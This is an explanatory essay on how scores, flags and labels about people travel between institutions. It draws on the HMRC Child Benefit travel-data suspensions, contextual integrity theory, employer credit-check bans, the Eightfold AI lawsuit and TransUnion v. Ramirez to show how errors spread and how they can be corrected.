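# When automated judgments about people cross from one setting to another

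## How a judgment about a person moves between settings

Banks, employers, border agencies and welfare offices all produce judgments about people in the form of scores, flags, labels and recommendations, some from computer systems and some from clerks. A lender scores borrowers to set loan terms, and a border agency tracks travellers to control who enters the country. Other institutions often use the same judgments to decide something else, such as whether a person gets a job or a benefit. This saves work and can catch fraud, but a person can also lose money or freedom because of a mistake made in another office, or because a judgment that was sound for its first purpose was used for a different one.

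In 2023 Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee from Staines-upon-Thames, flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back with his wife and two children for a five-day trip. In October 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to say it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, a payment to UK residents raising children. The Detail reported in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* that HMRC wanted a 12-page form, three months of bank statements, letters from his child's school and hospital records. Pilbrow replied that HMRC's own payroll tax records would show that he lived in Britain.

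The evidence against him came from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that the Home Office compared benefit claimants with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have stayed abroad. The matching used no learned model, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend a payment. Passenger details show who planned to fly, so they include people who cancelled, and the data left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked first for signs of continuing UK employment, and removed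 12% of the matches because they found them. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. The 59% may be a little high, because HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The 38% amounts to about 9,000 claims, so the travel data did contain information about residence, but much less than was needed to justify immediate suspension.

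### Contexts and the five parameters

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed a theory of privacy that helps describe what happened to Pilbrow's flight record. Its basic unit is the context, a sphere of social life, such as credit, medicine or air travel, with its own roles, purposes and expectations about information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, treats the purposes as most important because they explain why the roles and expectations exist. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, rejects other everyday meanings of "context", such as a website, an industry or a company's business model, as a basis for privacy policy. If a company's business model defined the context, anything the company wanted to do with its data would automatically fit.

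Expectations about information differ from one context to the next. An interviewer for a bank manager's post who asks whether the candidate is married has asked something improper, to take an example from Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context*; on a date the question is normal. Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy holds when information flows in line with the norms of its context. To describe a flow fully, one has to give five parameters:

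- the subject, meaning the person whom the information concerns;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, purchase or legal duty.

In *Networked privacy*, Marwick and boyd (2014) give an example of the same fact being shared twice. A man tells his doctor that he has HIV, and the doctor mentions it to her wife over dinner.

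| Parameter | Acceptable flow | Unacceptable flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The doctor |
| Recipient | The doctor, as physician | The doctor's wife |
| Information type | HIV status | HIV status |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Dinner conversation, without the patient's consent |

The two flows differ in sender, recipient and transmission principle, but the subject and the information type are the same in both columns. A rule that sorted facts into "private" and "public" therefore could not separate them. The norm protects the purpose of medicine as well as the patient's feelings, because people who expect their doctors to share what they learn may lie to them or stay away.

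*Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary of the theory, gives three possible results of comparing an information flow with the norms: conformance, breach and lacuna, which means that no existing norm covers the flow. A breach is only a provisional finding, and the analyst still has to weigh interests, values and the purposes of the context before condemning the practice.

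Pilbrow's case is harder to describe in these terms than the doctor's because the type of information changes along the way. The subject is Pilbrow throughout. The airline sends his details to the Home Office because immigration law requires it, and the Home Office passes a result to HMRC under the Digital Economy Act, which allows public bodies to share data to combat fraud. Both transfers have a legal basis, but a record of a planned journey becomes a suspicion that he lives abroad. Nissenbaum compares such steps to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data, such as credit scores and no-fly lists, from lower-order data. In her view, the norms for the original data do not automatically cover what someone infers from it. Shoppers may accept that a store knows what they bought but still object when it works out that they are pregnant. Most judgments about people are higher-order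 data in this sense, so permission to hold the underlying records does not necessarily cover the judgments drawn from them.

### Context collapse

A second idea, context collapse, comes from research on social media audiences. It is the merging of audiences or settings that were once separate, so that one audience judges what a person said for another. In 1985 the media theorist Joshua Meyrowitz argued that television and radio had removed barriers between social situations. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, applied this idea to Twitter. They asked users whom they imagined reading their posts and received 226 responses from 181 people, who were chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. Some pictured friends, others fans, others an ideal reader much like themselves. Since most accounts were open to anyone, the actual readers could be quite different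 people. Face to face, a person speaks differently at a job interview than at dinner with a partner, but a single public post has to serve for both.

Marwick and boyd later interviewed teenagers who knew the problem well. Hunter, aged 14, posted a joke on Facebook for his schoolfriends, and his sister replied, "Aw, baby bro". He also hid his posts about old-fashioned video games from his cousins, because they mocked his taste and he did not want his schoolfriends to see them do it.

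Some people merge their audiences on purpose, so Davis and Jurgenson split context collapse into intentional "context collusions" and unintentional "context collisions". The link between British travel and benefit records was a collusion by this test, because the two departments began discussing it in 2021 and had agreed on a legal basis by 2023. The pilot had looked for absences over the previous 12 months, while the rollout covered five years. That change was closer to a collision, because HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. When institutions do the merging, the classification depends on whose intention is considered, since Pilbrow himself intended none of it.

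Context collapse and a breach of contextual integrity often occur together, but they are different. Context collapse is a situation in which audiences that used to be separate see the same material, while a breach is a finding that a particular flow of information violates a norm. When Hunter's sister read his joke, two of his audiences had merged, but it is hard to name a norm she broke, since she was on his list of friends and nobody had leaked the joke to her. Conversely, a doctor who gossips about a patient to a surgeon with no part in the case breaches confidentiality, even though the information stays within medicine. Marwick and boyd connect the two ideas more closely, describing context collapse as a collision of information norms that people experience as a privacy violation.

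The idea also fits institutional judgments imperfectly. Hunter wrote his own posts and could hide them or choose other words. Someone an agency has flagged did not write the flag, often does not know about it, and cannot adapt it for a new reader. Whether a judgment is true is a separate question from whether it should be shared. An accurate diagnosis can reach people who should not have it, and a false entry can be shared in keeping with the norms. Pilbrow could have objected to the use of flight data for benefits even if the data had been right, and to the error even if he approved of the use.

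### Four routes, and what a correction repairs

Errors in official records often persist. In *Uncorrected*, the legal scholars Freilich and Price (2026) argue that legal institutions very often leave information uncorrected even when the mistakes are widely known. Their examples include background checks that disqualify job applicants for crimes they did not commit. They blame, among other things, poor communication between institutions. Even when someone does correct the source, how much this helps depends on how the judgment travelled.

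The simplest route is a lookup. A decision system searches reference data, meaning a list, file or score about a person, and acts on the result. If it searches the live list every time, deleting a false entry protects the person from then on, but it does not correct copies of the entry or reverse decisions that officials have already based on it. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, had both problems. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) records, an FBI agent filled out a form wrongly, and in January 2005 police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport because she was on the no-fly list. An official soon told her that her name had been removed, but the government still revoked her student visa while she was in Malaysia, and conceded only at trial that she was no threat. The judge thought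 it reasonable to connect her visa troubles with the agent's mistake, according to The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred*, and wrote that derogatory information can spread through government databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". The court ordered a cleansing of all the screening databases that the error might have reached, as Just Security, a law and policy site, explained.

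Byrne (2026), in *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist*, describes years of trouble with a US export-control list that has carried his name since 2009. The listed Sean Byrne was an alias that an Irish aircraft-parts firm had put on its paperwork, and the entry has no date of birth or passport number. Nasdaq stopped a share sale over it and DHL held up a parcel; each asked for documents and then cleared him. Apple, which already had his passport, refused him access to its developer service and had not answered his appeal when he wrote. This is one man's account, but in it each company decided only for itself, and Nasdaq's finding did not help him at Apple. Removing the alias from the list would help with every future search, but Byrne has no record of his own to dispute because he is not the person listed.

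A judgment can also enter a decision as one input among several. For example, an employer's system might rank applicants out of 100 points, 30 of which depend on an outside credit score. A false debt on one applicant's credit record lowers her total by 20 points, and she misses the interview list, although the employer's file contains no record of the debt. If the credit bureau deletes the debt and recalculates, her next application will use the correct score. But the employer may still hold the old score, and it will not reopen a filled post. If she also complains that even an accurate credit score is a poor guide to how well she would do the job, the bureau cannot fix that, because the employer chose to use the score.

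Errors in borrowed labels can harm people other than those first misjudged. To train a model, a developer needs past examples labelled with outcomes, and may take those outcomes from another institution's decisions. Suppose someone trained a fraud detector on HMRC's 2025 suspensions and labelled every suspended claim as fraud. About 14,000 of the 23,794 labels would be wrong. The model might learn to flag families who fly out and come home by ferry, or people in Northern Ireland, including claimants whom HMRC had never suspended. Reinstating Pilbrow's payments would not change the finished model. The developer would have to correct the labels and retrain it, and correcting one label among thousands would hardly alter the result. People wrongly flagged later would have no false entry in their own files to point to.

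Finally, several deciders may reach the same judgment about a person without passing it between them, because they use the same model. Researchers call this shared use of a model algorithmic monoculture. If an applicant sends the same truthful CV to five employers and all five run it through one vendor's product, she gets essentially the same answer from each. Correcting her record won't help if the record was right and the model misread it. Each employer can overrule the result only for its own vacancy. A repair by the vendor would reach all five employers if they install the new version, but it would not change past rejections. Shared training, in which developers build separate systems from the same data, labels or base model, could produce a weaker form of this pattern, but repairing one system would not repair the others.

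### Shared and independent errors

Systemic rejection, in which every decider a person applies to rejects them, can become much more likely when deciders share a source of error, even if each decider's error rate stays the same. Suppose a qualified person applies to five deciders, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on a single flag that is wrong for 10% of qualified people, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times as high.

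Complete independence is unrealistic, since employers read the same CV and lenders see the same income. In a more instructive mixed case, a shared flag wrongly rules out 1% of qualified people, and each decision-maker adds enough errors of its own to bring its total back to 10%.

| Source of the errors | Each decider's error rate | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
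| Five independent sources | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| A 1% shared flag plus independent errors | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| One shared flag | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In every row, an auditor who examined any decider alone would find the same 10% error rate, and people would face the same average of 0.5 wrongful rejections per five applications. Sharing changes how those rejections are distributed. When errors are independent, many people lose one application and succeed elsewhere, but when every decider relies on one flag, one person in ten is shut out everywhere and the rest never notice a problem. In the middle row, the flag accounts for only a tenth of each decider's errors, yet systemic rejection is about a thousand times as common as it would be if errors were independent.

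Recipients can lower the chance that a qualified person fails everywhere by checking a flag before they act on it. Suppose all five deciders use the same flag, but each first makes its own inquiry and catches half of the false flags, independently of the others. That chance falls from 10% to about 0.3%, although the flag is no more accurate. HMRC's payroll check was this kind of inquiry. When staff brought back a simplified version in autumn 2025, it led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November, without any correction to the travel data.

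## Credit reports and applicant scores in hiring

In the United States, lenders tell credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion whether borrowers are keeping up with their payments. The bureaus compile a file on each borrower and sell it to other lenders and to employers. In a 2010 survey, about 60% of employers ran credit checks on some or all applicants, as Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison report in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (2021). The bureaus market the files to employers as a guide to character, prudence with money and risk of fraud. Critics say that missed payments have little to do with how well people work, and that the checks make it harder for people who are already struggling to get hired.

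Employer credit checks don't require a machine-learning model. Hiring managers read the report and weigh it informally, and most firms let applicants explain a bad entry. When a payment record moves from a lender to an employer, the subject and information type in Nissenbaum's five parameters stay the same, but the recipient changes. The purpose also changes, from pricing a loan to choosing a worker. US federal law allows the transfer with conditions.

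### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, had told the Senate about a company whose files on 45 million people included neighbours' accounts of drinking, marital quarrels and adultery. The Act therefore covers much more than debts. A consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and is used, or meant to be used, as a factor in decisions on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply such reports to third parties.

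Two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, set out the Act's duties as part of a lawsuit against a hiring-software company. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, covers several of the same duties. In a hiring decision they apply roughly in this order:

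1. The agency may supply a report only for a purpose that the Act permits. Employment is one of them.
2. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report, and the applicant authorizes this.
3. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done so, that it will follow the notice rules below, and that it will not use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
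4. Before an adverse action, such as a rejection, that relies on the report, the employer sends the applicant a copy and a description of the applicant's rights.
5. If the employer still decides against the applicant after a reasonable wait, it sends a second notice.
6. If the applicant disputes an entry, the agency must investigate, correct it where appropriate, and notify the employer.

Agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". That duty was at issue in TransUnion v. Ramirez, where a credit bureau had flagged people as possible matches for a sanctions list. Agencies must remove most negative entries other than criminal convictions after seven years. A court can award each person between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages, for wilful violations.

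An applicant with a false debt on file can therefore do more about it than Sean Byrne could about the export-control list, because the applicant can see and dispute a file in their own name. But the Act mostly protects against secrecy and error. A true record of missed payments passes through all six steps unchanged, even if it has little to do with the job. The applicant may refuse authorization, but would then probably not get the job.

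### What happened when states banned the checks

Some states decided to keep even accurate payment records from most employers. Washington passed the first restriction in 2007, and eleven states eventually had one. The laws exempt many jobs, commonly in finance and management. Because the states acted at different times and exempted some occupations, economists could treat the bans as a natural experiment, comparing people and jobs that a ban covered with others that it did not. Friedberg and colleagues cite a finding that employers ran fewer credit checks after the bans took effect.

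Friedberg and colleagues studied the people the legislators meant to help, using a federal survey that followed 42,030 households from May 2008 to December 2013 and recorded whether people had work each week. The survey didn't include credit reports, so the researchers counted people as financially distressed if their household had been unable to meet all its essential expenses at some point in the past year. A second survey supports this proxy. Among people who had recently checked their credit score, 57% of those who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported a score of 620 or less, compared with 19% of the rest.

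Distressed people accounted for 2,888 of the 10,249 spells of unemployment in the sample. Once a ban was in place, their job-finding rate rose by 28% relative to distressed job-seekers in states without one. The improvement began only after the bans did, and only among people whose work history suggested they would seek jobs the bans covered, so a general recovery in those states is an unlikely explanation. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that the 28% increase shortened the average 26-week spell by about seven weeks. That looks slightly high, because if the weekly chance of finding work were constant, a 28% increase would shorten the spell to about 20 weeks, a reduction closer to six.

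*No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) studied the effects of bans on employer credit checks across neighbourhoods rather than individuals. It combined a 5% random sample of US credit files with government counts of jobs by where workers live and work. Because residents of the same neighbourhood commute to different places, the study could compare their employment in places with and without a ban in the same year. In census tracts with an average credit score below 620, employment rose by roughly 1.9% to 3.3% after a ban. The gains were largest in better-paid jobs and in government, while employment in finance, which the bans usually exempt, did not change. In tracts with average scores between 630 and 650, employment fell in relative terms.

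Clifford and Shoag examined 74 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2014 and found that, after a ban, a larger share of jobs in low-score areas required a college degree and previous experience. Employers may also have advertised fewer jobs. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortes, Glover and Tasci, 2022) estimates that vacancies in affected occupations fell by 5.5% relative to exempt occupations in the same counties and to the same occupations nationally. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers and in routine work, and smaller in occupations where employers commonly had other signals of ability. Cortes, Glover and Tasci infer that credit reports did contain information about how well applicants would perform. Because the 5.5% is a relative figure, part of it could come from employers shifting their hiring towards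 exempt occupations.

The results for Black job-seekers were the ones legislators had least expected. Clifford and Shoag found that a ban on employer credit checks raised the likelihood of unemployment among prime-age Black people by 1 percentage point relative to the change among white people. Bartik and Nelson (2025) studied the same state bans in *Deleting a Signal* and found that they lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary separations among newly hired Black workers by 4 points.

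### How removing a signal can hurt a group

Bartik and Nelson argue that a ban on employer credit checks does most harm to the group for whom credit reports were most precise compared with whatever replaces them. In their account, this relative precision matters more than average credit scores, which are lower among Black Americans and made hiding the reports look likely to help. Employers who lose the credit report fall back on interviews and other screening, where the standard deviation of the error is about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

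In a hypothetical example, ability averages 50 among both white and Black applicants, with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer hires anyone whose expected ability is at least 55. An interview yields a mark equal to true ability plus random error, which has a standard deviation of 10 for white applicants and 16 for Black applicants. The credit report yields a second mark, whose error has a standard deviation of 10 for both groups.

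A careful employer allows for the noise in a mark by starting from the average of 50 and moving only part of the way towards the mark. The right fraction is the variance of ability divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the interview alone, this is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.50, for white applicants and 100/(100 + 256), or 0.28, for Black applicants. When the employer combines the interview with the credit report, giving more weight to the more precise mark, the fractions are 0.67 and 0.58. Suppose a white applicant and a Black applicant each score 65 on both.

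| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability, interview and credit report | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| Estimated ability, interview only | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| Share of all applicants hired, interview and credit report | 27% | 26% |
| Share of all applicants hired, interview only | 24% | 17% |

The employer hires both applicants when it can see their credit reports, but only the white applicant after a ban, even though the two have identical marks and the report was equally accurate for both groups. Employers also make worse hiring choices when they know less about applicants, which would fit the rise in involuntary separations that Bartik and Nelson found.

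The result in this example depends on the employer wanting people of above-average ability. If the bar were 45, a noisy interview would leave most estimates close to 50, which is above the bar. The ban would then raise hiring in both groups, and more so among Black applicants. The example also assumes that the employer interprets the same interview mark differently depending on the applicant's race. US law forbids that, but interviewers can do it without noticing.

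Clifford and Shoag outline another mechanism that leads to the same outcome. In their model, employers believe that one group's average ability is high enough for the job and the other's is too low. A good credit report lets an applicant from the second group overcome that belief, and a ban on employer credit checks takes away that opportunity.

### How far the studies agree

A ban on employer credit checks can help people with bad credit while hurting Black job-seekers as a group. Employers can no longer hold a bad file against applicants of any race, but Black applicants with clean files lose evidence in their favour. The survey results are consistent with such a trade-off. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change in overall employment or in job-finding among people who were not financially distressed, but they could not rule out small losses. Distressed people had 28% of the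 unemployment spells, so if both groups started from the same job-finding rate, a fall of about 11% among everyone else would cancel the distressed group's gain. Clifford and Shoag's results suggest that some of the people who lose out may live in tracts with average credit scores of 630 to 650.

The findings on how new hires fared are harder to reconcile. Friedberg and colleagues found that distressed people hired after a ban kept their jobs longer and had fewer early separations, while Bartik and Nelson found that more Black new hires lost theirs. Both could be true, since the groups overlap only in part, but the survey included too few Black job-seekers in the ban states to test this. When Friedberg and colleagues applied the sample restrictions and definitions of the Current Population Survey, the government's main monthly survey of employment, their estimate became more negative and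 closer to Bartik and Nelson's. So some of the disagreement probably comes from how each team defined job-seekers.

All four teams studied largely the same small set of state bans, most of which took effect during or soon after the 2008–09 recession. In the survey data, the states with bans had higher unemployment than the others. Any other difference between those states and the rest could have shifted several of the estimates in the same direction, and more studies of this kind cannot fix that problem.

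Research on people whose bad entries expired avoids that problem, but the results are mixed. According to Friedberg and colleagues, employment rose among Swedish pawnshop borrowers when their default notices disappeared after three years, by about as much as the same researchers' estimate for the US bans implies. In the United States, one study found no effect when bankruptcy flags came off credit reports after seven to ten years. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that a ban may have a larger effect because it hides every kind of bad entry, including missed payments and court judgments.

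The case for a ban is therefore strong if the aim is to stop money trouble from keeping people out of work, but much weaker if the aim is to narrow racial gaps in hiring, because a ban's effect on those gaps depends on what employers use instead of credit reports.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Employers now use software that scores applicants. Eightfold AI, a company in Santa Clara, California, supplies a hiring platform that rates how well each applicant fits a job, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in a California court on 20 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They argue that this "Match Score" is a consumer report, and that Eightfold must therefore meet the same duties as a credit bureau.

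Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address, and got no interview. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold's customers typically review only highly ranked candidates. They say Kistler received no separate disclosure that anyone would compile a report on her, and no copy of the report or chance to dispute it before PayPal turned her down.

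Their description of the score relies largely on a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model first compares the text of the job description with the applicant's résumé, so that a data scientist at an insurer and a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology firm count as similar. The system then calculates more specific features, including the overlap in skills, the fit between past job titles and the vacancy, the similarity between the applicant's former employers and the one hiring, and the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidate and job, with known outcomes, combines these features into a prediction. In its marketing, Eightfold gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of such outcomes.

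Eightfold describes the result as a match to one position, not a stand-alone score for a person. This makes it less portable than a credit score, since each application produces a new number. But because the model learned from past employers' decisions, it can repeat their mistakes with new applicants, like the hypothetical fraud detector trained on HMRC's suspensions. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can later use it to assess the same person for another job or to assess other people.

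The two sides disagree about where the data come from. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources. They also allege that the company collected Kistler's social media profiles, location data and records of her internet and device activity, but they do so "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it without direct knowledge. Eightfold denies this, and Fisher Phillips quotes it as saying that it does "not scrape social media and the like". The company told HR Brew, for *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), that it uses what applicants choose to submit and what its customers authorize under contract, and that candidates can view and correct errors.

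In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not cover such software, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July its lawyers added that Eightfold neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. They called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", in a brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

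The Act's definitions are hard to apply here. An employer that ranks its own applications is not a consumer reporting agency, and neither is the company that made its spreadsheet. A firm that investigates applicants and sells the employer its findings plainly is one. Eightfold compares itself to the spreadsheet maker, while the plaintiffs compare it to the investigator, saying that it evaluates applicants itself and uses data the employer never held.

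In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the Act, took a view close to theirs. Its guidance, which Kistler and Bhaumik quote, stated that a developer could be "assembling" or "evaluating" consumer information if it used data from other customers or public sources to generate scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, which the court has to interpret for itself. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter instead.

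Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September, and she appears not to have ruled by early December. She has to consider whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether an exemption applies for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the consumer. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law, so even a decision for the plaintiffs would not establish what data Eightfold collects.

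The plaintiffs need to show only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures. They do not have to prove discrimination, unlike the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday, a suit over another vendor's screening tools. If they win, vendors of similar scores would have to obtain certifications from employers, and applicants would receive a disclosure beforehand and a copy of the report before a rejection that relied on it. The plaintiffs count a low ranking as an adverse action in itself, so on their reading applicants would have to receive the copy before the ranking took effect. That would be a large change for employers who use scores to sort thousands of applications.

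The right to dispute would help an applicant whose profile lists the wrong job title, but not one who gets a score of 2 because the model undervalues an accurately described career. The Act also requires reasonable procedures to assure accuracy, but its drafters had files of reported facts in mind. Courts would have to decide what accuracy means for a prediction about someone who never got the job.

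## A sanctions list matched against credit files

Accuracy was easier to judge in TransUnion v. Ramirez, where a credit bureau flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because they shared a name with someone on a government list. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, publishes the list. Americans generally may not do business with anyone on it, and merchants who do can face heavy fines.

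In 2002 TransUnion began charging lenders and car dealers extra for credit reports that carried an alert if the customer might be on the sanctions list. The alerts involved no learned model. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Ninth Circuit, 2020), software from an outside vendor, Accuity, compared only first and last names. Before TransUnion put a tax lien or a bankruptcy on someone's report, it also checked an address, date of birth or Social Security number. It skipped that check for the sanctions alerts because it had decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) did not cover them, on the grounds that Accuity stored the list. It also left the alerts off the copies of credit reports that it sent to consumers.

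Sandra Cortez sued in 2005, after an alert had held up her purchase of a car for hours. She was born in 1944, while the woman on the list, Sandra Cortes Quintero, was born in 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000, and in 2010 another appeals court confirmed that the Act covered the alerts. TransUnion then required names to match exactly, which lowered the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. It also changed the wording from "match" to "potential match", but still did not compare birth dates.

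### Ramirez at the dealership

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the couple had chosen a Maxima and negotiated a price before the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list".

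The salesman's report contained good evidence that the match was a mistake. It gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976, while the two listed men were born in 1951 and the 1960s. The salesman refused to check further, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name. The dealer would have risked a fine by selling to a listed man, and it lost nothing by turning Ramirez away because it still sold the car.

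TransUnion's staff repeatedly told Ramirez by phone that his report carried no alert, and the copy the company then sent him did not mention one. In a separate letter, dated a day later, the company told him that his name was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to demand its removal.

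Contextual integrity gives little reason to object to the basic flow of information here, because the sanctions list is public and a dealer has a legal reason to consult it. The error arose when TransUnion attached true entries about two other men to Ramirez's file. The Treasury's list contained no error about him that anyone could have deleted, unlike the no-fly list, which contained one about Rahinah Ibrahim.

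### Why name matching produces mostly false alerts

A short list can still produce many false alerts, because thousands of people may share each name on it. False alerts increase with the number of applicants, while correct alerts are limited to the listed people who apply for credit in the United States, presumably very few.

Suppose a bureau screens 10 million applicants, 20 of whom are on the list. The software catches all 20 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The 0.5% is roughly TransUnion's rate after 2010, and the other numbers are invented. The software would produce about 50,000 false alerts and 20 correct ones, so when a dealer sees an alert, the chance that the applicant is on the list is about 1 in 2,500.

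Comparing dates of birth as well as names removes most of the false alerts. Assume applicants' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years and are unrelated to their names.

| What has to match | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% |
| Name and decade of birth | 8,333 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Name and year of birth | 833 | 20 | 2% |
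| Name and full date of birth | 2 | 20 | 90% |

The last row holds only if the list gives everyone's full and correct date of birth, which it does not. The entry for one of the men matched to Ramirez lacked the last digit of his year of birth, and the export-control entry that has troubled Sean Byrne has no date at all. A listed person could also give a false date. A bureau might therefore ask for identification when the date is missing and drop the match when the dates clearly differ. Date of birth alone would have been enough to clear both Cortez and Ramirez.

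A birth date is less useful for very common names. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites a court's estimate that more than 125,000 people named David Smith live in the United States. If their births were spread evenly over 60 years, nearly six would share each birth date. The bureau therefore warned that companies may need several identifiers in addition to a name.

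False matches also affect some groups more than others. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, while 319 covered a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The CFPB found that surnames were similarly clustered among Asian and Black Americans. A common Hispanic surname on a list will therefore tend to produce more false matches than a typical surname among white Americans.

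TransUnion never showed that any of its alerts was correct. In October 2010, four months before Ramirez visited the dealership, Treasury officials warned the company that a product without basic checks "can create more confusion than clarity".

### The class and the jury's award

Ramirez sued in February 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people, including himself, to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011. Before the trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had given potential creditors the reports of 1,853 of these people during those seven months, and that the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its internal files. Since the class included only people who had asked for their own credit report, the total number with false alerts was probably much larger.

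The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the FCRA by failing to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, withholding part of people's files when they asked for them, and leaving out the required summary of their rights. Its award came to more than $60 million, made up of $984.22 per person in statutory damages and another $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit found the punitive damages excessive and reduced them to $3,936.88 per person, which brought the total to about $40 million.

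The appeals court let all 8,185 people share in the award, including those whose alerts had not left TransUnion's files. It considered them harmed because the accusation was serious, TransUnion had written to each of them about it, and any creditor could have obtained the reports at a moment's notice.

### When a stored flag becomes a harm

On 25 June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 5 votes to 4. The justices had to decide who had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. Both sides assumed for the purposes of the case that TransUnion had broken the Act. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the majority held that a plaintiff must therefore have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has passed a law that allows the suit.

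Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the false alerts as similar to defamation, a traditional legal wrong in which a statement injures someone when it reaches a third party. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to creditors met that test. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but Kavanaugh thought being called a potential terrorist was close enough to being called a terrorist. He compared the other 6,332 alerts, which had not gone to creditors, to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

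The 6,332 people also argued that they had faced a serious risk of TransUnion passing their alerts on. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue for damages if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely. An imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, but in the majority's view it cannot by itself justify damages. Kavanaugh added that nothing showed these people had known about the alerts.

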